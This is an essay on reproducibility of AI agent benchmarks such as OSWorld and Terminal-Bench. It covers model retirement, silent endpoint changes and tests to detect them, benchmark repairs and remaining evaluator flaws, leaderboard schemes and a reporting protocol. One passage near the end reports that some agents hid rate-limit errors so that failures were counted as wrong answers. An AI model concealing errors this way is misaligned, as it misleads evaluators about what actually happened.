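Speed is arguably part of an agent's quality, since a user who waits an hour for a simple edit has a worse assistant. This is a good reason to report time alongside the score. Aggarwal and colleagues did so and found that the open model Kimi K3 matched GPT-6 Astra's score on OSWorld but took 4.4 times as long per task. Under a strict time limit, Kimi K3 could have scored lower than GPT-6 Astra.

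The time also depends on who runs the model. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (2026) compared services that host popular open models and found that most charged within 5% of the official price, but their speeds varied much more. The official service was not always the fastest. A slow result may therefore be due more to the host than to the model.

### What an evaluator can control

A lab that runs its own grounding model can choose the GPUs, precision, serving software, chat template and number of replicas, and can keep other users off the servers. Aggarwal and colleagues, for example, ran their self-hosted open models in vLLM on one type of GPU. The lab can also measure how long each request waits and add replicas until the wait is negligible.

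A laboratory that uses a closed planner can't choose or see the GPUs, the precision, the batch sizes or the number of replicas, and the model's owner can change any of them during a run. Changes the owner makes to the model itself over the following months are a separate problem.

The laboratory can still record the duration, errors and retries of every planner call. If almost no attempts reached the time limit, slow replies probably had little effect on the score. If many did, the laboratory can run fewer environments in parallel or stop the task's clock while the agent waits for a reply. *ARE* has a version of the second option that counts every action as taking one second, however long the model took to answer.

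These records help only with late answers. An outside laboratory cannot identify a reply that differs because of a busy server or a lower-precision copy of the model. The company that owns the planner can reserve hardware for its own evaluations, as Anthropic points out. Its published score may therefore come from faster and steadier servers than any customer can use.

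## How results age as closed models and benchmark tasks change

Heron's laboratory ran its hypothetical agent three times between 4 and 6 August 2026. If another laboratory repeats the runs a year later, the planner's owner may have changed or withdrawn the model, a website used in a task may have a new layout, and XLANG Lab may have corrected some evaluators. Any of these changes can alter the score even if the second laboratory copies every published setting.

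### Snapshots, moving names and retirement

Owners of closed models often offer the same model under two names. A dated name, such as gpt-5-2025-08-07, refers to a snapshot, while an undated name points to whichever version the owner has chosen. For example, OpenAI's *Deprecations* lists gpt-4-turbo-preview as having pointed to the snapshot gpt-4-0125-preview. If a paper gives only an undated name, readers have to guess the version from the date of the experiment.

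Anthropic's *Model deprecations* lists Claude Opus 4.5 with a date in its name, but newer models, such as claude-opus-5-5, have none. A reader therefore can't tell from the name alone whether it refers to a fixed version.

A snapshot helps only while its provider keeps it running. After it is retired, every request to it fails. OpenAI normally gives at least six months' notice for its main models and three months for specialised variants, but sometimes only two weeks for previews. Anthropic gives at least 60 days' notice, and peer review can easily take longer than that.

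The table shows when the models behind some of the best-known 2025 results on OSWorld-Verified stop accepting requests. The last column gives the time from the date in each snapshot's name to that cutoff.

| Model | Result in 2025 | Shutdown date | Lifetime in months |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 35.8% alone | 19 February 2026 | 12 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 43.9% alone | 15 June 2026 | 13 |
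| computer-use-preview (OpenAI) | 31.3% alone | 23 July 2026 | 16 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 62.9% alone | 30 November 2026 | 14 |
| o3 | 56.0% in Agent S2.5, 53.1% in GTA1 | 11 December 2026 | 20 |
| GPT-5 | 63.4% in GTA1, 62.6% in Agent S3 | 11 December 2026 | 16 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 66.0% in Agent S3 | 22 January 2027 | 15 |

As of 5 December 2026, the first four models are no longer available, and o3 and GPT-5 will remain available for six more days. After 11 December, most laboratories will be unable to run Jedi with GPT-5, the combination missing from the earlier comparison with GTA1.

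An agent that uses several closed models can no longer be run in its original form once any one of them is shut down. CoAct-1 combined o3, o4-mini and a version of OpenAI's Computer-Using Agent. OpenAI shut down computer-use-preview, the version of that agent available through its API, on 23 July 2026, so the original CoAct-1 became impossible to run more than four months before o3's shutdown date.

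A retired model may still be available through Amazon's Bedrock service or the Google-managed version of Claude, which set their own retirement dates. OpenAI sometimes sells dedicated capacity for a model after its shutdown. Anthropic acknowledges that retirement deprives researchers of models for comparative studies. It has promised to preserve the weights and hopes to make past models publicly available again, but has given no date.

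Replacing a closed model with the one its owner recommends does not reproduce the old result, and the recommendation changes. In August 2026, OpenAI recommended gpt-5.6-sol in place of o3, but by November it recommended gpt-6.1-sol. Two laboratories that followed this advice three months apart would have tested different planners.

Providers can also remove settings. Anthropic removed temperature and two other sampling settings from the version of its API dated 21 October 2026, and a request that includes them now returns an error. Under earlier versions, Claude 4.7 and later models reject non-default values for these settings. A harness written in 2025 that sets the temperature to 0 therefore fails with these models, and a laboratory that removes the setting is no longer running the same configuration.

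### When the model changes but the name doesn't

*Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (2026) distinguishes two ways an endpoint (the address a harness sends requests to) can stop serving what a laboratory originally tested. In substitution, the provider serves a different model under the old name, perhaps a cheaper one. In drift, the provider considers the model the same, but part of its configuration has changed, so requesting a snapshot by name does not protect against it.

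Drift can have ordinary causes. According to *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025), providers may change their serving software or hardware to improve performance, or modify a model to resist new jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around its restrictions.

Faults can have the same effect. In September 2025, Anthropic reported that three infrastructure bugs had intermittently degraded Claude's answers during August and early September. One of them sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers configured for much longer inputs. The Claude Sonnet 4 results on the OSWorld-Verified leaderboard date from July, so these bugs can't have affected them. But a laboratory that tested the same snapshot in late August could have got a lower score with no way to tell why.

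One of several tests for such changes uses log probabilities, which show how likely the model considered each token. They carry much more information than the text alone, because the probabilities can shift while the most likely token stays the same. Repeated requests return slightly different values, so the test has to separate a real change from this noise. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* reports that simple statistics can detect a change as small as one additional training step. In that study, however, only 23% of the endpoints accessible through OpenRouter, a service that connects users to many providers, returned log probabilities.

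*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) describes B3IT, a test that detects changes in a model using only the text of its replies. It searches for "border inputs", prompts for which the model is almost equally likely to output either of two tokens. A tiny change in the model can greatly change how often each token appears. B3IT sends these prompts again later and compares the frequencies. It was about as accurate as methods that use more of the model's output, and it cost a thirtieth as much as the next best text-only tests.

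Suppose a model answers one such prompt with "yes" in 52 of 100 replies in August and 81 of 100 in November. Sampling alone would almost never produce a gap that large, so something behind the endpoint has probably changed. The same small change might have no visible effect on an ordinary prompt that gets "yes" 100 times out of 100.

*Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) presents a test that compares an endpoint with an authentic copy of the model on the tester's own machine. The test can detect quantised or retrained versions, and its requests are hard for a dishonest provider to recognise and treat differently. It suits a laboratory that rents an open grounding model from an outside host, but it can't check o3 or GPT-5 because outsiders have no authentic copy for comparison.

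These tests require a baseline, so a laboratory has to record the first set of replies when it runs the benchmark. It can't find out afterwards how the endpoint behaved that day.

A positive result also doesn't show the size or direction of any effect on OSWorld scores. New server hardware could change the log probabilities without changing the average score, like the rounding differences described in the previous section. A negative result is somewhat reassuring, but a few short text prompts hardly test how a planner reads a screenshot. The tests are probably most useful as an inexpensive way to decide when to rerun a benchmark. A laboratory could check the endpoint every day and spend the $260 for another run of Agent S3 only when the replies change.

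### The repairs in OSWorld-Verified

Benchmark tasks change as well, even if nobody edits them. XLANG Lab spent more than 400 hours checking OSWorld before its release in April 2024. Over the next 15 months, companies and researchers who used the benchmark still reported about 300 problems. These are the main types:

| Problem | Example | Typical repair |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Changed websites | Speedtest.net removed its option to export results as a CSV file | Update the evaluator, or check the page's address instead of its structure |
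| Blocked access | The ticket site SeatGeek kept out automated visitors | Use a proxy or a similar site, in this case Ticketek |
| Expired dates and bookings | A reservation task used a venue, Albion Basin, that had become unavailable | Choose another venue and allow later dates |
| Ambiguous instructions | "Download some image" is possible in a browser but not in GIMP alone | State which programs or features the agent may use |
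| Several valid results | An instruction to join two CSV files didn't mention the second header row | Give full marks for any reasonable version |
| Overly strict evaluators | A "$" sign in a currency cell counted as a difference | Ignore formatting that doesn't affect the content |
| Machine setup | Missing fonts changed the layout of documents | Install the fonts in the disk image |

The setup repairs also covered the timing faults described earlier, such as the cursor on the wrong line.

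Some of these problems arose because websites and booking dates had changed since 2024, but the ambiguous instructions and strict evaluators had been flawed from the start. Better agents helped expose these flaws by finding solutions the annotators had not considered. In one task, the annotators believed VS Code, a code editor, could not change its background as the user wanted, so they marked the task as impossible. Some agents did it with an extension and scored 0 under the original evaluator, while agents that gave up scored 1.

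XLANG Lab says its update mostly changed the evaluators and left the instructions alone, so that scores would stay comparable. Epoch AI, however, says the update changed most of the instructions as well as the evaluators. Even changing only the evaluator can make the same finished spreadsheet pass where it previously failed.

The lab released the new version of OSWorld in the same place as the old one, as an "in-place upgrade". Epoch AI found that people often still called it just "OSWorld". Readers may therefore need a result's date to tell which version it used, and even the date may not be enough for results from the second half of 2025.

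### Errors that remained after the repairs

Epoch AI reviewed OSWorld after the July 2025 update, when the best score was almost 70%. One reviewer inspected every task and another checked a random sample. They found that the maintainers had changed another 10% or so of the instructions since July and that roughly 10% of the tasks still had serious errors.

In one task, the agent had to fill the gaps in a table and calculate a median price. The reviewers got 25.27, but the reference answer was 24.93. In another task, a user wanted a rental car in Boston from the 10th to the 11th of the next month. The evaluator also required a time of noon on both days, which the instruction didn't mention.

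Those two errors made the evaluator reject correct work, but other errors let bad work pass. In one task, a user said the cells in a spreadsheet were too big to click and asked the agent to zoom out. The sheet started at 260%, and the evaluator checked only that the zoom level had fallen, so an agent that shrank the sheet to an unreadable 10% would pass.

Because the errors can raise or lower a score, adding or subtracting a fixed number of points can't correct an old result. The errors also make very high scores harder to interpret. The top result in August 2026 was 90.2%. If about a tenth of the tasks were still faulty, an agent near that level could gain more points only by passing faulty tasks, some of which reward the wrong result. This limit is approximate because later corrections may have reduced the number of faulty tasks.

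Epoch AI calls continual editing highly unusual for a benchmark that isn't meant to change, because it makes comparisons over time less meaningful. Freezing the benchmark's files would keep scores comparable for longer, but agents would continue to lose points for correct answers because of known errors. The websites used in tasks could also still change.

### Tasks that depend on live websites

Epoch AI estimated that about 10% of the tasks depend on live data from the internet. One task is to find the cheapest hotel in New York for two adults next weekend. Its evaluator checks for elements at exact positions in a TripAdvisor page's code, so a redesign of the site could make every agent fail. The correct hotel also changes from week to week.

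Aggarwal and colleagues looked for more stable tasks. A coding agent first sorted all 369 OSWorld tasks by how much they used the internet. Three people then decided independently whether each task required the agent to interact with a live public service. The researchers accepted tasks that only downloaded fixed files during setup.

Three reviewers agreed to keep 295 tasks and reject 67. Aggarwal and colleagues also excluded the seven on which the reviewers disagreed, removing 74 tasks in total, or 20% of the benchmark. This is about twice Epoch AI's estimate, probably because the researchers excluded any task that needed a live service, even if its answer didn't depend on changing data.

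The level of agreement suggests that another team applying the same rule would choose almost the same tasks. But the remaining 295 tasks cover less, since an agent can score well on them without dealing with a cookie notice, a redesigned menu or a site that blocks it.

OSWorld 2.0 includes its own web applications, which stay the same until the maintainers change them. These applications keep web browsing in the test, although they are presumably tidier than many public websites.

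### The same 217 successes on 361, 369 or 295 tasks

Because the eight Google Drive tasks are optional, OSWorld's instructions ask laboratories to state whether they counted 361 or 369 tasks. Suppose an agent solves 217 tasks outside Google Drive:

- If the laboratory leaves out the Google Drive tasks, the score is 217 / 361 = 60.1%.
- If it includes them and the agent fails all eight, the score is 217 / 369 = 58.8%.
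- If it includes them and the agent solves all eight, the score is 225 / 369 = 61.0%.

The first two scores differ by 1.3 points, although the agent performed identically on the 361 shared tasks. The gap grows with the score. At 90%, failing all eight extra tasks would lower the score by about 2 points, as much as many of the differences near the top of the leaderboard.

Readers can recalculate the score on either set of tasks if the laboratory publishes its results for each task. Otherwise, they can still work out the range of possible scores, as above.

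The uncertainty is much larger for the 295 tasks without live websites. If the 74 excluded tasks include all eight Google Drive tasks, then the other 66 come from the set of 361. An agent that solved 217 of the 361 could have solved all 66, leaving 151 successes out of 295, or none of them, leaving 217. Its score on the smaller set could therefore be anywhere from 51.2% to 73.6%. It would probably be far from both extremes, but the overall score isn't enough to calculate it.

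### GTA1 on the old and new versions

The best way to measure the effect of OSWorld's repairs is to run one agent on both versions. The GTA1 paper reports this comparison for GTA1 with o3 and the smaller grounding model. With a limit of 100 steps both times, the score rose 7.9 points, from 45.2% to 53.1%.

GTA1's developers announced the original result on 8 July 2025, and the other is dated 28 July in Yutori's copy of the leaderboard. A chart that labeled both results "OSWorld" would appear to show almost 8 points of progress in 20 days, with the same planner and step limit.

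GTA1 also has scores on both versions at 50 steps, and the GTA1 paper lists pairs for three other agents.

| Agent | Step limit | Original OSWorld | OSWorld-Verified | Change in points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GTA1 with o3, smaller grounding model | 100 | 45.2% | 53.1% | +7.9 |
| GTA1 with o3, smaller grounding model | 50 | 43.4% | 48.6% | +5.2 |
| Agent S2 with Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50 | 41.4% | 45.8% | +4.4 |
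| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 100 | 26.9% | 27.4% | +0.5 |
| UI-TARS-1.5 | 100 | 42.5% | 41.8% | −0.7 |

GTA1's gain at 100 steps is almost four times the 2.1-point standard deviation assumed earlier for the gap between two single runs, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance. Its gain at 50 steps and Agent S2's gain are also larger than chance would usually produce, but the two UI-TARS changes are not.

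The last row may compare two different models. The paper labels both results UI-TARS-1.5, but the leaderboard lists the 41.8% under UI-TARS-250705, apparently a later version. If the later version was better, the comparison hides a drop in the score from some other cause. If it was worse, the repairs could have raised the score by more than the table shows.

These pairs also don't isolate the effect of the repaired tasks. In the same update, XLANG Lab moved the evaluation to Amazon's cloud and adjusted the waiting times, and it ran the agents itself. Some of GTA1's 7.9 points could therefore come from machines that opened applications on time. Running the old evaluators on the new machines would help separate the two causes. It would be easier to save the final files from one set of attempts and score them with both the old and new evaluators, which would also remove run-to-run variation.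 This would measure the effect of the evaluator changes, but not of the changes to instructions or websites.

No single adjustment converts original OSWorld scores to scores on the new version. Adding 8 points to every score would be about right for GTA1 but would greatly overstate UI-TARS-1.5-7B's performance.

### The Terminal-Bench audit

In a larger comparison, Buchanan and colleagues ran 19 coding agents on Terminal-Bench 2.0 and on the corrected version 2.1 described earlier, which resulted from their audit of 2.0. People and language models had reviewed the 89 tasks in version 2.0 before its release, but users filed more than 50 defect reports within months.

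The researchers built an audit system with three AI agents. The first collected the task files, earlier attempts and user reports. The second looked for defects and proposed repairs. The third challenged the second's conclusions and ran the task's reference solution, which should always pass. Human maintainers made the final decisions.

The 28 defective tasks, 31% of the benchmark, had problems of three types, and some had more than one:

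- In 57% of the defective tasks, the instructions and the tests disagreed. One test required a database file to stay identical byte for byte, but the instructions had not mentioned this.
- In 43%, or 12 tasks, something outside the benchmark had changed after release, such as a software package or a web page.
- In 29%, the machine's memory, disk space or time limit was too small, or the environment had some similar problem.

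The second group shows that coding tasks in containers age too. If a task installs the newest version of a package each time, its environment can change even though its own files don't. Rerunning the reference solution is a good way to detect this, because a solution that used to pass will fail. The AI auditors were much less reliable at detecting it, and the cheaper ones often disagreed about which tasks had drifted.

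The system flagged 35 tasks, including 20 of the 28 that the maintainers finally repaired, for a precision of 57.1% and a recall of 71.4%. This was not an independent test, because the system had helped choose the repairs. On 34 tasks from another collection, Harbor-Index, it flagged 14, and people confirmed defects in 12 of them. It also missed several defects, including a wrong reference answer.

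The 12-point gain mentioned earlier was the largest. On average, an agent that scored 60% on the old version would score about 64.5% on the new one. Five tasks accounted for almost 63% of the total change in success rates on the repaired tasks. At most 15% of attempts at these five passed before the repairs, and more than half passed afterwards. The old tests had often rejected the agents' valid solutions.

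Stronger agents generally gained more from the repairs. Of the 28 repaired tasks, 19 were hard, and correcting the test for a hard task doesn't help an agent that can't solve it. The two weakest agents, which had scored below 40%, lost a little, possibly because some repairs made the tests stricter. OSWorld's repairs may have had a similar effect, since GTA1 and Agent S2 gained several points while UI-TARS-1.5-7B hardly changed.

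Corrections can also lower scores across a whole field. *An Illusion of Progress?* (Xue, Qi and colleagues, 2025) showed that problems with the evaluations had inflated the reported success of web agents, as Aggarwal and colleagues note. Older scores can therefore be too high or too low, depending on whether the benchmark's evaluator was lenient or strict.

### Why rankings last longer than scores

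Although scores on Terminal-Bench changed by up to 12 points, the order of the 19 agents stayed much the same. Buchanan and colleagues measured this with Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and about 0 when they are unrelated. Without ties, it is

ρ = 1 − 6 Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

where n is the number of agents and d is how many places each one moved. The result was 0.958, with a 95% interval of 0.881 to 0.979. For 19 agents, this corresponds to a Σd² of about 48, or a typical move of about one and a half places. The largest was three places, by Claude Opus 4.6 in the Claude Code harness.

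A repair that raises every agent's score equally doesn't change their ranking. For example, if XLANG Lab corrected five broken evaluators and every agent then passed those tasks, each score on 361 tasks would rise by 1.4 percentage points. An agent overtakes a higher-scoring one only if its gain exceeds the other's by more than the original gap between their scores.

Rankings can also stay the same when the tasks change much more. Aggarwal and colleagues tested how well small subsets could replace their 295 OSWorld tasks. For each of nine models, they chose a subset using the other eight models' results, then compared the ninth model's scores on the subset and the full set. With 51 tasks, the estimated scores were off by 4.2 points on average, but the nine models ranked in the same order as on the full set. The researchers warn that such subsets may need rechecking as agents improve.

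A single correlation can make rankings look more stable than they are. It can easily be high when the agents range from weak to strong, because a change of a few points can't move a weak agent past a strong one. Leaderboard readers often care more about the top few agents, where the gaps are small. In the OSWorld pairs above, GTA1 stayed first and UI-TARS-1.5-7B stayed last, but Agent S2 and UI-TARS-1.5, which had been only 1.1 points apart, changed places. Agent S2 also had a limit of 50 steps instead of 100.

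Correcting a benchmark can also change which agent looks best for a particular purpose. Buchanan and colleagues gave agents extra time and counted the tasks that each solved at least once. By this count, GLM 5.1 solved eight more tasks on the corrected version than on the original and overtook GPT-5.4, whose total barely changed.

All of these comparisons test every agent on the same benchmark version. The stability disappears if a leaderboard mixes versions. GTA1 scores 10.6 points higher on OSWorld-Verified than UI-TARS-1.5 does on the original OSWorld, but the gap was only 2.7 points when both were tested on the original.

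### Finding out why a score has changed

Suppose a laboratory repeats the Heron evaluation in August 2027 with the same snapshot and settings, and the average of three runs falls from 61.5% to 57.0%. The laboratory can't tell from the two averages alone whether the planner, the websites, the evaluators or the machines caused the drop.

The laboratory can check some of these causes separately. It can score the saved files from 2026 with the current evaluators to reveal any change in the scoring. It can also compare the results on tasks with and without live websites. If the score on the 295 more stable tasks has not changed, the planner is unlikely to be the main cause.

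An agent made only from open models can serve as a control. The laboratory would run it alongside Heron in both years, with the same weights and serving software. If the control falls by 0.5 points while Heron falls by 4.5, Heron's extra loss is 4.0 points. With three runs of each agent per year and a standard deviation of 1.5 points per run, the 95% interval for the extra loss is 0.6 to 7.4 points. With one run of each agent per year, the interval would be −1.9 to 9.9 points, and the laboratory could not rule out chance.

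This comparison works only if the control is similar to Heron. A redesigned website might hurt one agent more than the other, especially if only one can run code. If the two agents use the same harness and score similarly on the same types of task, a large extra loss for Heron points to its planner or the planner's servers.

The laboratory still couldn't separate those two possibilities. New weights, lower precision and a misconfigured server could all produce the same loss, and only the planner's owner can see which occurred. If the owner had retired the snapshot, the laboratory could still measure how the control and the benchmark had changed, but it would have no new Heron score to compare.

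## Rules for comparing results between laboratories

Two laboratories can compare their agents by having one operator run both under the same conditions. Alternatively, each can run its own agent and publish enough detail for others to judge how similar the conditions were. Existing schemes use one or both of these approaches, and every scheme leaves some of the causes described so far uncontrolled.

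### OSWorld-Verified: the maintainers run the agent

At first, every team ran OSWorld on its own machines. XLANG Lab came to think this made scores less comparable over time. Teams that found a broken task had little reason to report it, so they gradually moved to separate versions of the environment, and some changed tasks in ways that raised their scores.

To get onto OSWorld's verified leaderboard, developers now arrange a meeting with the maintainers, who run the agent's code themselves. Developers must upload the agent's implementation, let the maintainers publish it, and write a report explaining how the agent works, but they may keep the model's API private. A "trusted institution" can instead send its own monitoring data and trajectories, which are step-by-step records of what an agent saw and did. The benchmark's official page lists verified results separately from self-reported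 ones and links to the verified trajectories.

Results are stronger evidence when the maintainers run the code themselves, because they control the machines, the task files and the evaluators. When another laboratory sends trajectories instead, the maintainers can check what the agent did, but they have more difficulty telling from screenshots whether an overloaded server caused a failure.

Neither route establishes how precise the score is. Most entries are still single runs, and the copy of the leaderboard on Yutori doesn't list the reasoning effort. A developer can therefore follow all the rules and still report a score that is a point or two higher by chance.

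### The Holistic Agent Leaderboard: shared software and public logs

*Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) describes a scheme covering nine benchmarks in coding, web browsing, science and customer service. OSWorld is not among them, but the project had to solve many of the same problems. It ran nine models on 21,730 task attempts, which cost about $40,000.

An agent needs only one Python function, which takes a task and returns an answer. The project's software starts the machines, copies the files, enforces time limits, records every model call and scores the result. It can run the same agent on a laptop, in Docker or on hundreds of virtual machines in Microsoft's cloud. The team can therefore change the model, the harness or the benchmark without rewriting the other two.

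Before this comparison, researchers had tested four or more of these models in the same harness on only two of the nine benchmarks.

The project also publishes its logs, which contain about 2.5 billion tokens of model calls. After spending about $1,000 on TAU-bench, a customer-service benchmark, the project's researchers searched the logs with a language model and found that the benchmark's official example agent had real test tasks in its prompt. They would not have found this from the scores alone, and they discarded the results.

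Shared software did not stop model providers from varying the models they served. Together AI, a hosting company, replaced DeepSeek R1 with a newer version on the day the new version was released and kept the same endpoint name. OpenRouter's default settings could send one call to a 4-bit copy of a model and the next to an 8-bit copy. Most of the leaderboard's results also come from single runs, because the team could not afford to repeat them.

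### cua-speedrun: one hosted setup and 50 tasks

Aggarwal and colleagues designed cua-speedrun, the system used for many of the measurements above, to compare desktop agents on speed and cost as well as score. It runs the agent and the desktop in separate sandboxes (isolated environments) on Modal, a cloud platform. Developers supply their own agent loop, which can be a single Python file. The system records the hardware, settings, seeds, actions and screenshots for each evaluation.

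Developers who run the benchmark on their own Linux machines lose the uniform hardware. Closed models run on their owners' servers wherever the benchmark is run, so the owners can change the models' speed and price.

To make evaluations cheaper, the researchers looked for a small set of tasks that would represent the 295 OSWorld tasks without live websites. They described each task by 18 numbers: the partial scores of nine models and, for each model, a 1 or 0 for full completion. Two tasks are close together if the same models succeeded and failed on them. The researchers then chose the subset that minimised

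2 × (mean distance between selected tasks and all tasks) − (mean distance among selected tasks) − (mean distance among all tasks)

This quantity, called the energy distance, is zero when the subset has the same mix of score patterns as the full set. For example, if a third of the full set consists of tasks that only the strongest models can solve, about a third of the subset should too. A program started from up to 100 different subsets, repeatedly swapped one task for another in each until no swap reduced the distance, and kept the subset with the smallest distance.

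To choose the size of the subset, the researchers repeated the earlier test, leaving out one model at a time, with different numbers of tasks. They took the smallest size at which the estimated and true rankings had a correlation of at least 0.95, both at that size and at the sizes one task above and below. This gave 50 tasks, which took 15% of the full set's running time. The saving was much smaller on OSWorld 2.0, where the same rule kept 52 of 63 eligible tasks.

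With 50 tasks, the estimated OSWorld scores were off by an average of 2.2 points. But the error was 4.4 points with 49 tasks and 4.2 with 51, so the low error at 50 is probably partly due to luck. Random subsets of 50 tasks with a similar spread of difficulty had an average error of 4.0 points. The careful selection may therefore be little better than random selection of this kind. Either way, the score on 50 tasks is only a rough estimate of the score on 295.

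### Reference runs and side-by-side tests

The AI Alliance, a group of companies and research institutions that promotes open AI, hosts the CUBE registry of packaged benchmarks. Each entry has a "reproducibility journal", where anyone can record how a standard agent scored on particular infrastructure with particular software versions. The journal has no ranking, and nobody verifies the scores. It is meant to show whether an environment has changed, so results for new agents don't belong in it.

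Running a familiar agent can reveal a fault in a new setup. If a standard agent normally scores 45% and a laboratory gets 38%, the laboratory should look for a problem before it tests anything else. So far there is little data for such comparisons, and the entry for version 0.2.0 of the OSWorld package had no submissions. The package also lists 368 tasks, whereas counts of 361 and 369 are used elsewhere.

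On Computer Agent Arena, an online platform from XLANG Lab, a user describes a task, two agents attempt it on identical machines, and the user judges which did better. A slow website or a busy hour is therefore likely to affect both agents. However, users choose the tasks, so another laboratory can't repeat the same test later, and a user may prefer a result that an evaluation script would reject.

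### OSWorld 2.0: official settings and company results

The public OSWorld 2.0 leaderboard, which Epoch AI uses as its source, has a default limit of 500 steps. The benchmark's developers ran every model in the *OSWorld 2.0* paper on the same tagged release, with the same judge model and the same wait after each action.

Companies also publish their own results, and these are harder to compare. Steel.dev lists three partial scores within about five points of each other:

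| Agent | Partial score | Conditions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 77.9% | August release, modified tasks and grading, Claude Opus 4.8 as judge |
| Simular Sai | 73.0% | Reported by Simular, which helped create the benchmark |
| GPT-6 Astra | 72.6% | Offline subset of the August release, simulated delays, highest score at any effort level |

The order of these three agents could easily change if they were all run with the same settings. The GPT-6 Astra figure also benefits from being the best of several results, although the higher effort levels may have improved performance beyond what chance would explain.

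### What each scheme controls

| Scheme | Who runs the agent | Held fixed | Left open |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OSWorld-Verified | The maintainers, or a trusted institution | Tasks and evaluators at a given date; machines if the maintainers run it | Number of runs, reasoning effort, 361 or 369 tasks |
| Holistic Agent Leaderboard | The project's team | Evaluation software, cost accounting, harness within a comparison | Run-to-run variation, changes by model hosts |
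| cua-speedrun | The developer, usually on hosted machines | Desktop, input system, task subset | Harness, closed models' servers, performance on other tasks |
| CUBE journal | Anyone | A known agent and recorded versions | Whether the reported score is correct |
| Computer Agent Arena | The platform | Task and type of machine within each pair | Mix of tasks, users' standards |
| OSWorld 2.0 company results | Each company | Nothing across all companies | Release, tasks, judge, choice of effort level |

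No scheme in the table fixes the servers behind a closed planner, because only the planner's owner can.

### Objections to shared schemes

If everyone depends on one operator, a fault in the operator's setup can lower every score. Comparisons within the leaderboard won't reveal the fault, because all the agents ran under the same conditions. The operator may also have interests of its own. XLANG Lab develops the OpenCUA models that appear on its leaderboard, Kapoor and colleagues received API credits from OpenAI, and Aggarwal and colleagues received computing credits from Modal. These ties are a good reason for outsiders to check the results, though they are not evidence of bias.

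Publishing the code and trajectories makes such checks possible. XLANG Lab recommends that future benchmarks keep both central and independent evaluation. An outside laboratory could rerun three or four agents with well-separated scores, rather than the whole leaderboard, and see whether it gets the same order and similar scores.

Cost is a harder problem to solve. Kapoor and colleagues left Claude Opus 4.1 out of one web benchmark because they expected it to cost about $20,000 to evaluate. In *OSWorld 2.0*, the best configuration of Claude Opus 4.8 cost about $72 per task, or about $7,800 to run all 108 tasks once. Four runs would cost about $31,000, which few university groups could afford for a single result.

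A laboratory can limit its claim to what its runs support. One run is enough to show that an agent scoring 20% is better than one scoring 3%, but it can't establish a lead of 2 points. Requiring the same number of runs from everyone would waste money on obvious differences and still leave the small ones undecided.

OSWorld-Verified lets a company give the maintainers access to a model that nobody else can use. The maintainers can confirm the agent's score, but other laboratories can't repeat the run, and the company could serve the evaluators a faster or otherwise different version than it serves its customers. Banning these results would exclude some of the strongest agents, so it seems better to accept them, label them as private, and ask for a second result that outsiders can reproduce.

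A common setup can also favour some models. Kapoor and colleagues found that on Online Mind2Web, which uses live websites, Claude models did better in a harness called BrowserUse and OpenAI's models did better in one called SeeAct, so a leaderboard that used only one of these would have made one company look better. A general-purpose harness does not fully solve the problem. The team wrote one for several benchmarks, and specialised harnesses beat it in 20 of 24 comparisons on two of them.

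cua-speedrun avoids some of this bias by fixing the desktop and the tasks but letting each model use its developer's public reference agent or native interface. The comparison is then between whole agents. A laboratory that wants to compare the models themselves should report results in a shared harness as well, and treat a lead that appears in only one harness as a property of the combination.

Scores on a small subset of tasks may stop reflecting performance on the full set for agents that are better than the ones used to choose the subset. There are already signs of this in cua-speedrun, where four configurations of three different models tie for first place at 91.6% on its 50 OSWorld tasks. Their scores on the full set could still differ by several points.

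Aggarwal and colleagues also ran an experiment in which overfitting made a good fit to known agents misleading. They asked a coding agent to find a better way to select and score 32 OSWorld 2.0 tasks, using results from six models. Over 34 attempts, the error on those models fell from 2.43 points to 0.01, but the error on a seventh model, whose results the coding agent never saw, rose from 3.90 to 4.00.

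Laboratories can keep using the subset for routine tests, but they should run each new leading agent on all 295 tasks at least once. If the agent's subset and full-set scores differ by much more than the 2 to 4 points seen in the original tests, the maintainers should choose a new subset.

### A protocol for separate laboratories

Most laboratories will continue to run their own agents, if only because of cost and confidentiality. The following rules would make their results easier to compare. No published study has tested the rules together, but there is evidence for each one.

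1. *Name the benchmark release, the list of tasks counted and any judge model.* Repairs to OSWorld raised one agent's score by almost 8 points and barely changed another's, so readers can't convert between versions. The OSWorld 2.0 results above show that the release date alone is not enough if a company also changes the tasks or the judge.

2. *Give the planner's dated snapshot, its host and its effort setting, and report the tokens used per task.* A dated snapshot fixes the version until its owner retires it, but effort labels are vaguer. LiteLLM, a program that connects harnesses to different providers, translates "high" into 4,096 reasoning tokens for Claude models, while OpenAI doesn't publish the equivalent figure. Nor can readers correct for an unknown setting by assuming that more reasoning helps. In 21 of the 36 comparisons by Kapoor and colleagues, higher effort gave the same accuracy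 or a lower one.

3. *Publish a second result with an open-weight planner in the same harness.* Other laboratories can repeat this result after the closed planner has gone. The open result needn't be competitive, but the model should be able to use the harness's main features.

4. *Run a fixed reference agent on the same setup.* This is the open-model control from the previous section, used here to compare laboratories instead of years. Every laboratory should run it with the same weights, numerical precision, serving software and harness. It estimates how much of a score difference comes from the machines, as the example below explains.

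5. *State the resources of each desktop, the number of parallel environments and the number of model replicas.* Anthropic's experiment with coding agents found a 6-point difference between a strict resource limit and none. Sharing a server or waiting in a queue for a model can also slow an agent down.

6. *Check the setup under full load before the first run.* The laboratory should start all the desktops together, open each application, confirm that the tasks begin in the right state and send model requests at the expected rate. It should also test whether clicks and keystrokes arrive correctly. A check with one desktop would miss the delays that appear when 16 start at once. Doing this before the evaluation also prevents the laboratory from deciding that the setup was faulty only after it has seen a disappointing score.

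7. *Report infrastructure errors separately, with the score before and after retries.* Kapoor and colleagues found that some agents hid rate-limit errors, so the evaluation software counted those tasks as wrong answers. In three of their benchmarks, agents met at least one obstacle such as a crashed browser or a missing file in about 40% of failed tasks. They couldn't tell how many of these tasks would otherwise have succeeded, which is why the laboratory should publish the errors and not just subtract them.

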